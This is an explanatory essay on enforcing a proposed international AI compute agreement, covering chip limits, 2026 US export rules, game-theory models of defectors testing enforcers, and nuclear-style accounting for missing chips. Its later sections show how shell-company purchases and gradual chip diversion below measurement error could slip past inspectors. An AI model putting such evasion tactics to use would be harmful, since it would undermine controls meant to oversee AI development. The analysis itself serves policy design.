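# How defectors might test enforcement of an international compute agreement

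## What a compute agreement would control and who might break it

An international compute agreement is a proposed kind of treaty under which states would limit or monitor the computing hardware used for advanced artificial intelligence (AI). "Compute" means computing power. No such treaty exists as of December 2026, but researchers have drafted several. One of the most detailed drafts is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit whose researchers regard smarter-than-human AI as a threat to human survival. The draft proposes a coalition led by the US and China that would cap the size of AI training runs, locate the world's AI chips and monitor how their owners use them.

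Any compute agreement needs an enforcer to detect violations and respond to them. The enforcer could be a treaty body, a group of states or a single government. The agreement will also have defectors, the states, companies or networks that break the rules or prepare to. A defector usually cannot tell in advance how much the enforcer sees, or how much the enforcer will sacrifice to punish a violation (its resolve). It can find out through a test, a limited act that shows whether the enforcer notices violations and whether it punishes them. For example, a firm might send a few dozen chips through a broker, or a government might keep inspectors waiting at a gate for a week, and then watch the reaction.

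### Why chips are the handle

An AI model acquires its abilities in training, a long computation that adjusts billions of numerical settings. Training takes data, algorithms and compute, and compute is the easiest to police. Data and algorithms are information, which can be copied at almost no cost and sent across a border in seconds. The chips that supply compute must be manufactured, shipped and housed in buildings with power and cooling, so someone can count them.

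Chips are also expensive. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s, the Nvidia chips the field uses as a yardstick, cost about $500,000 in 2025, and a leading developer needs thousands. Very few firms can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how states could enforce AI agreements, lists the bottlenecks. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging step that joins them to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch firm ASML builds the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. An enforcer with access to these companies could track nearly every new AI chip from the factory onward.

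However, limiting compute is becoming a less effective way to control AI. Better algorithms let developers reach a given ability with less computation, and new methods let them spread training across smaller or more scattered machines. Koopmanschap and Barten expect both trends to force limits down over time. Their analysis also leaves out consumer graphics cards, which are far harder to register. Scher and colleagues respond by adding restrictions on AI research, which inspectors cannot count the way they count chips.

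### Counting in FLOP

A FLOP (floating-point operation) is one arithmetic operation, and the size of a training run is the number of FLOP it takes. Chip speed is measured in FLOP per second. An H100 chip peaks at about 10^15 (a million billion) FLOP per second. Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one H100.

To get from chips to FLOP, multiply the number of chips by their peak speed, by the share of that peak they reach in practice, and by the running time. Assume 40% use:

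1,000 chips × 10^15 FLOP per second × 0.4 = 4 × 10^17 FLOP per second

10^24 FLOP ÷ 4 × 10^17 FLOP per second = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

Sixteen H100s at the same rate need about five years for the same run. Both times assume 16-bit numbers. An H100 works roughly twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which would halve the time needed, so an agreement that limits FLOP has to specify how to count them as well as how many are allowed.

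### Three enforcement tasks

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that wherever there is enough capacity to violate an agreement, that capacity must be under control. They derive three tasks from this principle.

At sites it already knows about, the enforcer's task is to keep monitored chips compliant. All chips sit in monitored facilities, where inspectors at first have continuous physical access. Tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, mechanisms inside the chips and reruns of declared computations show whether the operator is doing what it declared. If doubt remains, the operator switches the hardware off and inspectors verify that it stays off. Koopmanschap and Barten think this regime is technically sufficient because, in the worst case, someone can cut the power to a whole building from one point.

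Tracking new chips means following each one from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation at a monitored site. By default, authorities would refuse any transfer outside the system, and they would halt production at any factory they could not track. The authors expect this to work for now too, because a secret factory able to make leading AI chips is not feasible today.

The weak point is finding hidden chips, meaning hardware that already existed when the agreement began and that its owner never declared. If the tracking of new chips works, the enforcer has to solve this problem only once, when the agreement takes effect. But smaller data centres are harder to detect, and they become much harder to find below a threshold that Koopmanschap and Barten place near 10,000 H100-equivalents, a site drawing about 10 megawatts.

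Koopmanschap and Barten's study leaves out two things a defector would want to learn from a test. It considers only technical feasibility, leaving aside law, commerce and sovereignty, any of which might stop an inspector before physical limits do. It also stops at detection and doesn't cover what the enforcer would do with a discovery or whether that would deter anyone.

### How strict the limits would be

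Four of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare contain numerical limits. One is the MIRI draft. The other three, all from 2025, are a paper by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues on a global "pause button", *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human*. The last column below shows how many H100s would reach the banned size in 90 days, calculated from the 40% assumption above.

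| Proposal | Ban on training above | Monitoring or licensing above | Limit on capacity | H100s to reach the ban in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites | about 320 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | none given | none given | about 3,200 |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | ban above 10^19 FLOP per second, licence above 10^17 | about 320,000 |
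| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | ban above 10^20 FLOP per second, licence above 10^18 | about 320,000 |

The bans differ by a factor of a thousand. Scher and colleagues defend the lowest threshold by arguing that nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and that setting the limit too high could be catastrophic. Their ban would forbid training some models that were on the market when they wrote. They estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. They also set a lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, for post-training, the further training of an existing model.

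A low limit on training compute is harder to enforce. A defector with 320 hidden H100s could complete a run that MIRI's draft forbids in about three months, at a site far too small to detect. Under the Miotti or Aguirre limits, the same defector would need hundreds of thousands of chips, and a project that size is difficult to hide. MIRI's draft therefore caps unregistered clusters at 16 H100-equivalents. The enforcer doesn't have to catch a run in progress, because a larger unregistered cluster is itself a violation. A defector could still break the rules within the cap. Sixteen H100s, which fill two standard servers, would need five years for a forbidden run, but they would pass 10^22 FLOP, the level at which the draft requires approval, in about 18 days.

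Stricter limits also cost less to test. A defector needs 17 chips to exceed MIRI's cap, roughly half a million dollars of hardware at 2025 prices. Exceeding Miotti's outright ban on capacity would take about 10,000 chips, costing more than $300 million. Strict limits add safety margin, but they also make more low-cost violations possible.

### Rules and talks in December 2026

The closest thing to a compute agreement today is a set of US export rules, which apply whether or not the buyer's government agrees to them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security bars exports of the most advanced AI chips to China. Since January 2026 it has reviewed licence applications for less advanced chips, up to about the level of Nvidia's H200, case by case. Before that, it presumed refusal.

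The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets the conditions. A chip's "total processing performance", its speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes, must be below 21,000, or about 1.3 H100-equivalents. Its memory bandwidth must be below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the company ships to US customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test samples before export. License applications that don't meet these terms still face a presumption of denial. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a "paucity of orders" for the H200 from Chinese buyers as China builds its own chip industry.

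A further rule, in force since 19 November, covers rented computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires exporters to get a licence for advanced chips bound for overseas data centres that supply significant compute to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres and exporters must check who owns their customers. Sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need licences, because the agency sees a higher risk there of diversion, the movement of controlled chips to a forbidden user. Recipients with a US parent company are exempt if the exporter files reports. Companies with sales under way have 90 days to obtain the new licences, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). The rule also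 formally ended the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from the Biden administration that the agency had never enforced.

Diplomacy is at a much earlier stage. China and the United States held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, within an existing round of trade talks, as Global Times reported in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, during President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and to open a channel for AI incidents. The White House text does not define an incident, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said such dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". It would be hard to argue that a treaty with a standing inspectorate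 is not global governance.

The November meetings added little that bears on compute. Before they began, Bessent expected the two sides to compare methods for testing models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Neither government had by then said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). In Shenzhen on 19 November, President Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, but neither side has explained how that would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The two leaders meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Nothing they have agreed so far covers how many chips either country may hold or gives anyone a right to inspect a data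 centre.

### Tests, accidents and cheating for gain

Suppose a state has accepted MIRI's cap and an inspector finds 24 H100s in an unregistered server room. The violation may be an accident, for example if a university department merged two small clusters without reading the rules. Or the owner may have wanted the computing power and hoped to keep it. A forbidden training run was probably not the aim, because it would take 24 H100s more than three years. But they could exceed the post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP in about four months, and somebody might well think that worth the risk. Or the owner may have cared little about the chips and wanted to learn how long the inspectors would take to find them and what they would do then.

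Mistakes, cheating for gain and tests of enforcement look alike when first discovered, but later conduct offers some clues. A party that made a mistake has reason to report it, correct it and open its records. One that is cheating for gain will tend to keep the hardware or replace it, while one that is testing may give it up readily and try a slightly different violation elsewhere. These clues are not conclusive, because a careful tester can apologise convincingly and a careless laboratory can repeat an honest mistake.

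The categories also overlap, since a smuggler who moves chips only for profit still learns which routes the authorities watch. Even an honest mistake can work as a test if nobody reacts, because the party responsible and any other state that hears of it learn something about the enforcer. It is therefore safer to define a test by what it reveals than by the defector's intent, though motive still matters for how severe a penalty should be.

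### States, companies and smuggling networks

A state is the most capable defector and has the most to lose. It can build or shelter a large facility, close its airspace to surveillance aircraft, tell its electricity companies not to cooperate and delay inspectors. But a member state also benefits from the agreement's limits on its rivals and could lose that benefit if a violation were proven, so it has reason to prefer acts that it can explain away.

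An enforcer has a good deal of leverage over a company if the company's home government cooperates, because a company has registered premises, auditors, customers and often a licence it needs to keep. Whether the government would cooperate is an open problem. Koopmanschap and Barten do not model how the United States and China would check each other's policing of their own firms. Punishing a company can also harm diplomatic relations. The US authorities have investigated since 2024 whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based provider of computing power, violated export controls by diverting Nvidia chips to China. In ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), Trump suggests that the Commerce Secretary may have held back restrictions on the firm to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing.

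A smuggling network is a loose chain of brokers, shell companies and freight agents. It has no stake in the agreement and no reputation to protect, and after a seizure it can dissolve and reappear under another name. It can treat a lost shipment as a business cost and use what it learns to plan the next route. The enforcer has leverage mainly over the places the goods pass through, which is why the November rule comes with a warning that the United States may penalise countries that tolerate evasion, for instance with import restrictions or new licence requirements.

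These types of defector can work together. A state may let a network bring in chips for a company to use, then deny knowing about it. An enforcer who catches the network's broker has found the violation but not the most important defector, the state.

### What export controls cannot show

US export controls supply most of the available evidence on how people get around limits on AI chips. Their main weakness as a guide to a compute agreement is that China never consented to them. China therefore breaks no commitment when its firms obtain restricted chips, and it has no duty to search a warehouse or explain a discrepancy. The record shows how many chips get through when the destination country has no obligation to help stop them. If China signed an agreement, its customs service and police would have that obligation, and far fewer chips might get through. But a signatory might also enforce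 the rules in public while using the same smugglers in private, and export-control data cannot show which is more likely.

The United States also limits what China may buy without restricting its own data centres, whereas a compute agreement would bind both countries, and an American company or agency could be the defector. Chips that China designs and makes for itself mostly fall outside the export rules, but an agreement would have to count them. A single government writes the US rules and can change them at will, as it did twice in 2026, loosening them in January and tightening them in November. Buyers who watched these changes learned about American policy, but not how a treaty body would treat a proven violation.

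The practical evidence transfers better, because a broker in Southeast Asia would fill in much the same customs forms under a treaty as under US law, and investigators would face similar delays in tracing a shipment. Arms control is the better source on how governments behave when they have signed an agreement and begin to test its limits.

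## Why a defector runs a small test first

Cold War strategists worked out the logic of testing a commitment, and the best-known account is in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of the economist Thomas Schelling's 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. In his example, a parent forbids a child to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with bare feet in the water, then stands up, then wades at the same depth, then goes slightly deeper, arguing at each stage that nothing has really changed. Before long the parent has given up the rule and asks only that the child stay in view.

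Small violations can succeed because commitments are vague at the edges. Schelling thought this was unavoidable, since nobody can define a promise in full detail, and even people who guard their rights jealously overlook small trespasses when enforcing them is too much trouble. No government starts a war because a few drunken soldiers have wandered over its border. A commitment doesn't operate below some threshold, and usually neither side knows exactly where that threshold is.

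An opponent can test how serious a commitment is by probing it "in a noncommittal way", for instance by stopping a convoy or flying over a border. If the other side resists, the opponent calls the incident an accident or blames a subordinate, which heads off retaliation and avoids a visible retreat. If nobody objects, it repeats the act on a larger scale, and the first trespass becomes a precedent. A numerical limit, such as the cap of 16 H100-equivalents in MIRI's draft, sets the legal line but doesn't settle whether anyone would think a seventeenth chip worth responding to.

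The political scientists Alexander George and Richard Smoke found governments behaving in much this way. Their 1974 book *Deterrence in American Foreign Policy* examined 11 cases between 1948 and 1962 in which, by their account, American deterrence failed. According to Levy (2008), in *Deterrence and Coercive Diplomacy*, they concluded that an opponent's method depended on how it saw the American commitment. If it thought the commitment was weak, it went straight to a fait accompli, a change made all at once that the other side must accept or try to undo. If it found the commitment ambiguous, it used a limited probe, a small crisis it could control and reverse, to make Washington clarify what it would defend, as China did in the Taiwan Strait in 1954–55. If it had no doubt about the commitment but saw a weak spot in it, it applied steady pressure there, as the Soviet Union did when it blockaded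 Berlin in 1948.

George and Smoke concluded that in nearly all these cases deterrence failed in stages. Gradual failure gives the defender warning and time to strengthen its position, but it also gives the challenger feedback for its next move. They also found that almost every challenger had first concluded that it could calculate and control the risks. A small test offers that control, because the defector chooses its size and can stop after seeing the reaction. Levy adds that people tend to avoid risks they cannot calculate, even when they would accept a high but known risk.

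Schelling suggested that enforcers who cannot respond reliably to every violation may do well to occasionally react more strongly than a violation deserves, so that no opponent can be sure a small step is safe. He thought the Soviet Union misjudged the risk of small steps in Cuba, where it gradually expanded its presence until the United States reacted. He suggested that the Korean War may also have begun as an incident its planners hoped was too small to draw an American response.

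This history is weak evidence of how often testing works. George and Smoke studied failures of deterrence because they wanted to describe how it fails, and they lacked access to the records of the mostly communist governments on the other side. Their list probably omits cases in which an opponent tried something small, met a firm response and backed down.

### Conditions that favour small steps

A defector that gets away with one small step and then takes another is using salami tactics. *Salami Tactics* (Maass, 2021) defines these as repeated, limited faits accomplis that gain influence at a rival's expense without provoking major retaliation. The method is common. Maass cites Dan Altman's finding that since the First World War, states have been about nine times more likely to gain territory by fait accompli than by coercive threat.

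Maass built a simple game to find out when the method appeals. One state decides whether to take a step, and its rival then decides whether to retaliate. The rival does better to let the step pass when:

cost of retaliating > chance of reversing the step × (loss now + further losses feared)

Suppose, in arbitrary units, that a violation does 1 unit of harm and that sanctions would do 5 units of harm to the enforcer. Suppose also that sanctions have an even chance of reversing the violation and preventing any further harm. The enforcer then gains from retaliating only if it expects more than 9 units of further harm otherwise. Its reason to punish such a small violation is mainly to prevent what may come next, so the defector has a strong incentive to insist that it will go no further.

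Maass combines this condition with the state's own calculation to derive five circumstances that favour salami tactics. The rival would lose a lot by retaliating, the step is hard to reverse, and the state loses little by taking it. The state can also calm its rival's fears about further steps, even though it expects to gain from them.

A compute agreement between the United States and China would have most of these features. Sanctions would disrupt trade that both countries value, and a defector could cheaply exceed a cap as low as MIRI's. It could also blame a broker or a careless administrator for the excess, and if it got away with 17 chips, it could try 50. Inspectors can seize a server or cut its power, which is far easier than driving an army off seized land. But once the owner has used the chips to train a model, someone can copy the model file in minutes. A chip violation is therefore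 easiest to reverse at the beginning, when doing so also seems least worth the trouble.

Maass illustrates the model with two cases two centuries apart. In the 1810s the United States took Florida from Spain in pieces. President Madison sent agents to encourage rebellions and annexed the districts around Baton Rouge and Mobile. He publicly condemned private adventurers, then used their successes as evidence that Spain had lost control. When General Andrew Jackson seized Spanish forts in 1818, President Monroe said he had exceeded his orders. Spain was defending a collapsing empire and could not also fight a war with the United States, so it ceded Florida in 1819.

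The other case is Russia's expansion into Georgia and Ukraine, which includes an example of a state that went ahead although it probably expected punishment. This is rational in the model when:

(1 − chance of reversal) × (gain now + further gains expected) > cost of the step + punishment

A test is useful to a defector only if the result could change its decision. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 even though Western sanctions were nearly certain. By the end of 2015, its prime minister put their cost at more than $100 billion, probably more than President Putin had foreseen. A defector that wants something that much and thinks nobody can take it back will not change its plans because of what it learns about the enforcer's resolve.

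The two cases illustrate Maass's five conditions but do not test them. He chose both because they fit his model closely, and he did not study cases in which states held back, which he left to future research.

### What a test is worth

How much would a defector gain by finding out? Suppose it believes there are two kinds of enforcer. A resolute one punishes every violation it sees, large or small, and a weak one punishes none. The defector puts the chance that it faces a resolute enforcer at 0.6. A large breach, such as a forbidden training run, would bring it 10 if unpunished and cost it 10 if punished. The units are arbitrary. On average the breach is worth:

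0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 10 = −2

So the defector does not attempt it. Now give it the option of a small violation first, one that gains 1 if unpunished and costs 1 if punished. Taken alone this is also a bad bet, worth 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. But the enforcer's reaction tells the defector which kind of enforcer it faces. If punishment comes, the defector stops, having lost 1. If nothing happens, it goes ahead with the large breach and collects 11 in all:

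0.4 × (1 + 10) − 0.6 × 1 = 3.8

Two bad bets have become a good one, although the odds, the large prize and the large penalty have not changed. The improvement comes entirely from information, because the defector now commits the large breach only in the 40% of cases where it will succeed.

To deter this plan, the enforcer would have to raise the penalty for the small violation above about 7.3, so that 0.6 times the penalty exceeds 0.4 × 11 = 4.4. That is more than seven times what the violation is worth, and a judge or trade minister looking only at the violation would call it disproportionate.

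The example depends heavily on the assumption that an enforcer who ignores small violations will ignore large ones too. If enforcers generally overlook small violations but punish serious ones, a quiet response to the test means little, and a defector who relies on it can expect to be punished for a larger breach. Schelling reads Cuba this way.

### Hidden tests and open tests

The calculation also assumes that the enforcer sees the test. Suppose instead that it sees a small violation only half the time, while a large breach is still impossible to miss. Silence now has two possible explanations. With probability 0.4 the enforcer is weak, and the defector collects 11. With probability 0.3 the enforcer is resolute and sees the test, and the defector loses 1. With probability 0.3 the enforcer is resolute but sees nothing, so the defector gains 1, goes on to the large breach and loses 10:

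0.4 × 11 − 0.3 × 1 + 0.3 × (1 − 10) = 1.4

The plan is still worthwhile, but much less so. Before the test, the defector thought the enforcer was 60% likely to be resolute. If the enforcer doesn't respond, that estimate falls to 43%. If the enforcer detects only one in three small violations, the estimate falls only to 50%, and the defector expects to break even on the large breach. If it detects fewer than that, a lack of response no longer justifies the large breach, but the small violation is then worthwhile on its own.

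| Chance the enforcer sees the small violation | Value of testing, then committing the large breach if nothing happens | Value of the small violation alone |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.8 | −0.2 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| 33% | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 20% | −0.04 | 0.76 |

The two right-hand columns move in opposite directions. Better surveillance makes small violations less profitable in themselves, but if the penalty stays low, it makes them more useful as tests because the defector gets a clearer answer. An enforcer that pays for better detection but keeps its penalties token could end up facing more of the breaches it cares about most.

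The same calculation applies if a resolute enforcer sees the test but decides it is too trivial to pursue, because the defector cannot tell this from a failure to detect the test.

A defector can test the enforcer's ability to detect violations or its resolve to act on them. To test detection, it hides a small violation as well as it can and waits to see whether anyone notices. It might buy 30 chips through a shell company and install them in an unregistered room. To test resolve, it commits a violation the enforcer is bound to see, perhaps by refusing inspectors entry to one building on a declared site, and waits to see whether anyone responds.

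Which kind of test is useful depends on what the defector plans to do afterwards. If it plans an obvious breach, such as expelling all inspectors or building a data centre visible from orbit, it needs to know whether the enforcer would act on a violation it had seen. A hidden test is a poor way to find out, because a lack of response may only mean that nobody noticed. But a defector that means to stay hidden throughout, with many clusters each too small to find easily, doesn't need to know why nobody responded. Either explanation is good news for it, and each small violation is worth the risk if the enforcer sees fewer than five in six of them.

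Open tests are riskier for the defector, which cannot easily deny the act and may have to back down in public. In many real probes, the defector therefore acts where the enforcer can see but has an innocent explanation ready.

An enforcer can influence which kinds of test are available to a defector. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, imagines the Soviet Union taking West Berlin in steps, first with military advisers, then with tanks for training, then by closing the road to the city. At no point could anyone say with confidence that an invasion had begun. American troops stationed in Europe helped to prevent this. They were too few to defeat the Red Army, but it would have had to attack in strength to get past them, which would have made its intentions clear. Inspectors who work permanently inside a data centre have a similar effect, because an operator who wants to misuse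 the chips must either deceive them daily or throw them out, which is unmistakable. Inspectors can't do this for chips whose location the enforcer doesn't know.

### Enforcers with a reputation to protect

So far the weak enforcer has left every violation unpunished. It might do better to punish the test to appear resolute. Economists have studied this idea using Reinhard Selten's chain-store game. A company has shops in many towns, and in one town after another, a local competitor decides whether to open a rival shop. If one opens, the company can accept the competition or start a price war. A price war hurts both sides, so in any single town the company would rather accept the competition.

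Under Selten's assumptions, the company can't credibly threaten to fight the first few entrants to scare off the rest, though that seems the natural strategy. In the last town nobody is left to scare, so the company acquiesces, and everyone knows it will. Fighting in the second-to-last town therefore can't protect the last one, so the company acquiesces there too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to the first.

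Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, changed only one assumption, making competitors slightly unsure of the company's payoffs so that they suspect it might like to fight. Even a little doubt is enough to restore the threat. A company that loses money by fighting will now fight early entrants anyway, because each fight keeps the suspicion alive and acquiescing once would end it. Milgrom and Roberts (1982) reached a similar result in models with more detail about the businesses involved. They stress that the strategy makes sense only if there are many potential entrants, because the benefit of punishing one is that it deters the others.

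In the worked example, suppose a weak enforcer bluffs by punishing the test with probability q. The defector still stops if the test is punished, so its plan is now worth 3.8 − 4.8q. If weak enforcers bluff more than about four times in five, the test is no longer worth running. If they always bluff, the defector loses 1 and learns nothing. A weak enforcer has good reason to bluff whenever punishing the test would hurt it less than the large breach would.

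A weak enforcer's bluff is harder to sustain when the defector already doubts the enforcer's resolve. Suppose the defector puts the chance that the enforcer is resolute at only 0.3. A large breach then has an average gain of 4, even without a test. If weak and resolute enforcers both punished every test, punishment would not change that estimate, and the defector would go ahead with the large breach. Punishment can change the defector's mind only if weak enforcers punish at most three in seven tests. At that rate, a punished test raises the estimate from 0.3 to 0.5, just enough to make the defector hesitate. Punishing tests therefore protects enforcers with a poor reputation less than those with a good one.

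Bluffing also requires an enforcer that can act as one and punish visibly. A single government can impose a penalty that it doesn't think is worthwhile and keep its doubts private. A coalition of states would have to agree on the penalty first, and the reluctant members would probably complain in public. The punishment deters only its target unless other potential defectors hear of it. Publicity matters more for deterring companies and smuggling networks, which are numerous, than for deterring the few states able to build a large AI programme.

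### Letting a first test pass

A rival line of work finds that an enforcer may do better to let the first challenge go. Treisman (2004) points out that punishment uses up resources, so a state that fights the first of several threats may have less left to deter the others. If even highly resolute states let some challenges pass for this reason, observers have no grounds for reading restraint as weakness. One of his examples is late nineteenth-century Britain, which gave way to the United States in the Americas while it faced a challenge from France.

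Levine and Ohanian (2024) give the same advice in *When to Appease and When to Punish* for an enforcer facing a single opponent. Their game has a small first attack, which they call "probative", and a possible larger one. Some challengers are ordinary opportunists who weigh gains against penalties. Others are committed and make the first attack whatever the threat, then try to withdraw. Some succeed, and the rest go on to the large attack. The enforcer announces its penalties in advance and incurs a loss if it goes back on them.

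An enforcer who waits for the large attack avoids punishing challengers who would have stopped anyway. Suppose one challenger in five is committed and half of those go on to the large attack. Suppose also that a challenger gains 0.1 from the small attack and 1 from the large one. A believable penalty of 1.1 after the large attack cancels everything an opportunist could gain, so opportunists stay out and the enforcer has to punish in one case in ten. The same penalty after the small attack would deter opportunists equally well, but the enforcer would have to impose it in one case in five.

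Where waiting is the best policy, weak and resolute enforcers both let the first attack pass, so their inaction doesn't reveal which type they are. Levine and Ohanian even call this inaction a sign of strength, since only an enforcer with a believable threat in reserve can safely wait. In other conditions, the familiar view that restraint invites a larger attack is right. If punishing is a small burden for a resolute enforcer and a very large one for a weak enforcer, only the resolute one punishes at once, and the weak one's restraint invites the large attack. Opportunists then always make the first attack, because they gain from learning which type of enforcer they face. The worked example fits this case. In a third case, large attacks do so little harm that no enforcer bothers to deter them.

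Levine and Ohanian apply this to history, with mixed success. They count Turkey, which invaded Cyprus in 1974 and went no further, as a committed challenger that stopped, and Hitler and Putin as committed challengers that did not. They see NATO's bombing of Serbia over Kosovo in 1999 as a case in which punishing early attacks prevented a larger one. They assign these labels with hindsight, which a government deciding in the first week whether to respond would not have. The invasion of Cyprus was also full-scale, which makes it a questionable example of a small probing attack.

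The more serious difficulty for a compute agreement is Levine and Ohanian's explicit assumption that the small attack gains too little to be worth making for its own sake. The easier it is to withdraw, the smaller that gain must be. If attempts to withdraw fail half the time, the small gain must be less than the large one. If they fail one time in ten, it must be less than a ninth of the large one, and if they always succeed, no gain is small enough. Someone with 17 undeclared chips can withdraw very easily, by handing them over or switching them off.

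If the enforcer in the worked example never punishes small violations, the defector commits one and gains 1. It learns nothing, because both kinds of enforcer would have let the violation pass. The large breach is therefore still worth −2, and the defector, which is always free to stop, goes no further. This is better for the enforcer than a policy that reveals which kind of enforcer the defector faces, since that information is worth 3.8 to the defector. But the defector can repeat the small violation, and ten repetitions gain it as much as one unpunished large breach. Levine and Ohanian's game allows only one small attack, so it cannot represent salami tactics. The fear of further losses that, for Maass, makes a small step worth resisting comes from this kind of repetition.

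An enforcer can therefore reasonably wait if it is certain to see a large breach, has a penalty for it that its members cannot easily abandon, and can tolerate the small violation even if it is repeated. This might be true when a state delays inspectors for a day at a site they have visited every month for years. Undeclared chips usually don't meet these conditions, because the enforcer may never see the next stage, and a penalty imposed after a model has been trained and copied has to outweigh whatever the defector can gain by keeping it. When many defectors are watching, an early punishment also deters others besides the one punished, as Milgrom and Roberts's argument implies.

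The enforcer can also learn from tests. Where Levine and Ohanian's enforcer has made its threat believable, opportunists stay out, so anyone who does attack must be committed. The attack shows that the threat failed to deter the challenger, but not whether the challenger has one limited aim or many. In Maass's terms, this raises the further losses the enforcer fears, and may make it worth punishing a violation that was previously too small to punish. Where the enforcer's threats are weak, opportunists test it routinely, so it learns little about a violator from a single violation. Honest mistakes also make intentions harder to infer. The lower the limit, the more of these mistakes the enforcer will catch, and the less it can learn about intentions from any one violation.

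## Small hidden violations and the limits of measurement

Whether the enforcer notices a hidden test depends largely on how accurately it can measure. Every count of chips or kilograms has some error, and a violation smaller than that error can go unnoticed for years because the enforcer cannot tell it from an ordinary mistake.

### How nuclear inspectors account for material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states keep civilian uranium and plutonium out of weapons, has worked on this problem for decades. Its inspectors compare what a plant's records say should be there with what they find. The difference is "material unaccounted for", which the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) calculates as:

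material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

At a plant that handles only countable items, such as finished fuel assemblies, the amount of nuclear material unaccounted for should be zero, and any other figure needs investigating. A plant that handles powder, gas or liquid rarely gets zero because scales and samples are imprecise. Sometimes the figure is negative, and the plant seems to have gained material.

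The seriousness of a loss of nuclear material depends on what someone could make with it and how quickly. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) measures material in "significant quantities". One significant quantity is roughly the amount with which a bomb becomes possible: 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. A state could turn plutonium metal into bomb parts in 7 to 10 days, but would need one to three months for plutonium in spent fuel. Inspectors should detect a loss in about the time this conversion takes, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*.

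A state can take a significant quantity all at once, which the agency calls abrupt diversion, or in many small amounts, which it calls protracted diversion. The inspection goal has a component for each. For the quantity component, inspectors must be able to conclude that no significant quantity has gone missing over an accounting period, usually a year. For the timeliness component, they must check more often that nobody has taken one abruptly. In practice the agency gives more weight to the quantity component, according to the Washington think tank FDD (2017).

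At a large plant, ordinary measurement error can exceed a significant quantity. The glossary lists the error that a well-run plant should expect when it balances its nuclear material accounts, expressed as a standard deviation (about two-thirds of results fall within one standard deviation of the truth). It is 0.2% for uranium enrichment and 1% for plutonium reprocessing. For a reprocessing plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, 1% is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. If inspectors set the alarm on the annual balance to go off in 5% of years when nothing is missing, it will go off in about 6% of years when 8 kg is missing.

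A compute agreement could define its own significant quantity. Under MIRI's draft, that might be 320 H100s, which could finish a forbidden training run in about 90 days. Inspectors who checked chip inventories only once a year could arrive long after the model was trained. Stolen chips can also be reused, unlike the plutonium in a bomb.

### Losing 100 chips a month

Because chips have serial numbers, a chip inventory should show no discrepancy, like an inventory of nuclear fuel assemblies, but only if inspectors can check every serial number and the owner cannot swap a chip for a dummy. Otherwise inspectors have to rely on records of chips received, sent for repair or scrapped, and these records contain mistakes.

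Suppose an operator has 100,000 chips, and each monthly balance has a random error with a standard deviation of 200 chips. Someone removes 100 chips a month. The enforcer accepts a 5% chance of accusing an honest operator, so it raises an alarm when the shortfall exceeds 1.645 standard deviations, or 329 chips. A single month's check has only about a 13% chance of detecting the removal.

Adding up the monthly balances over a longer period makes a steady loss easier to detect. If 100 chips go missing each month and each balance has a random error of 200 chips, the total loss after n months is 100 × n chips, while the random error grows only to 200 × √n because the monthly errors partly cancel.

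| Months added together | Chips missing | Random error (one standard deviation) | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 200 | 13% |
| 4 | 400 | 400 | 26% |
| 12 | 1,200 | 693 | 53% |
| 24 | 2,400 | 980 | 79% |
| 43 | 4,300 | 1,311 | 95% |

After four months the defector has 400 chips, enough for the run that MIRI's draft forbids, and the enforcer has only about a one in four chance of having noticed. A defector who steals half as many chips each month can continue four times as long at the same risk of detection, and so ends up with twice as many chips.

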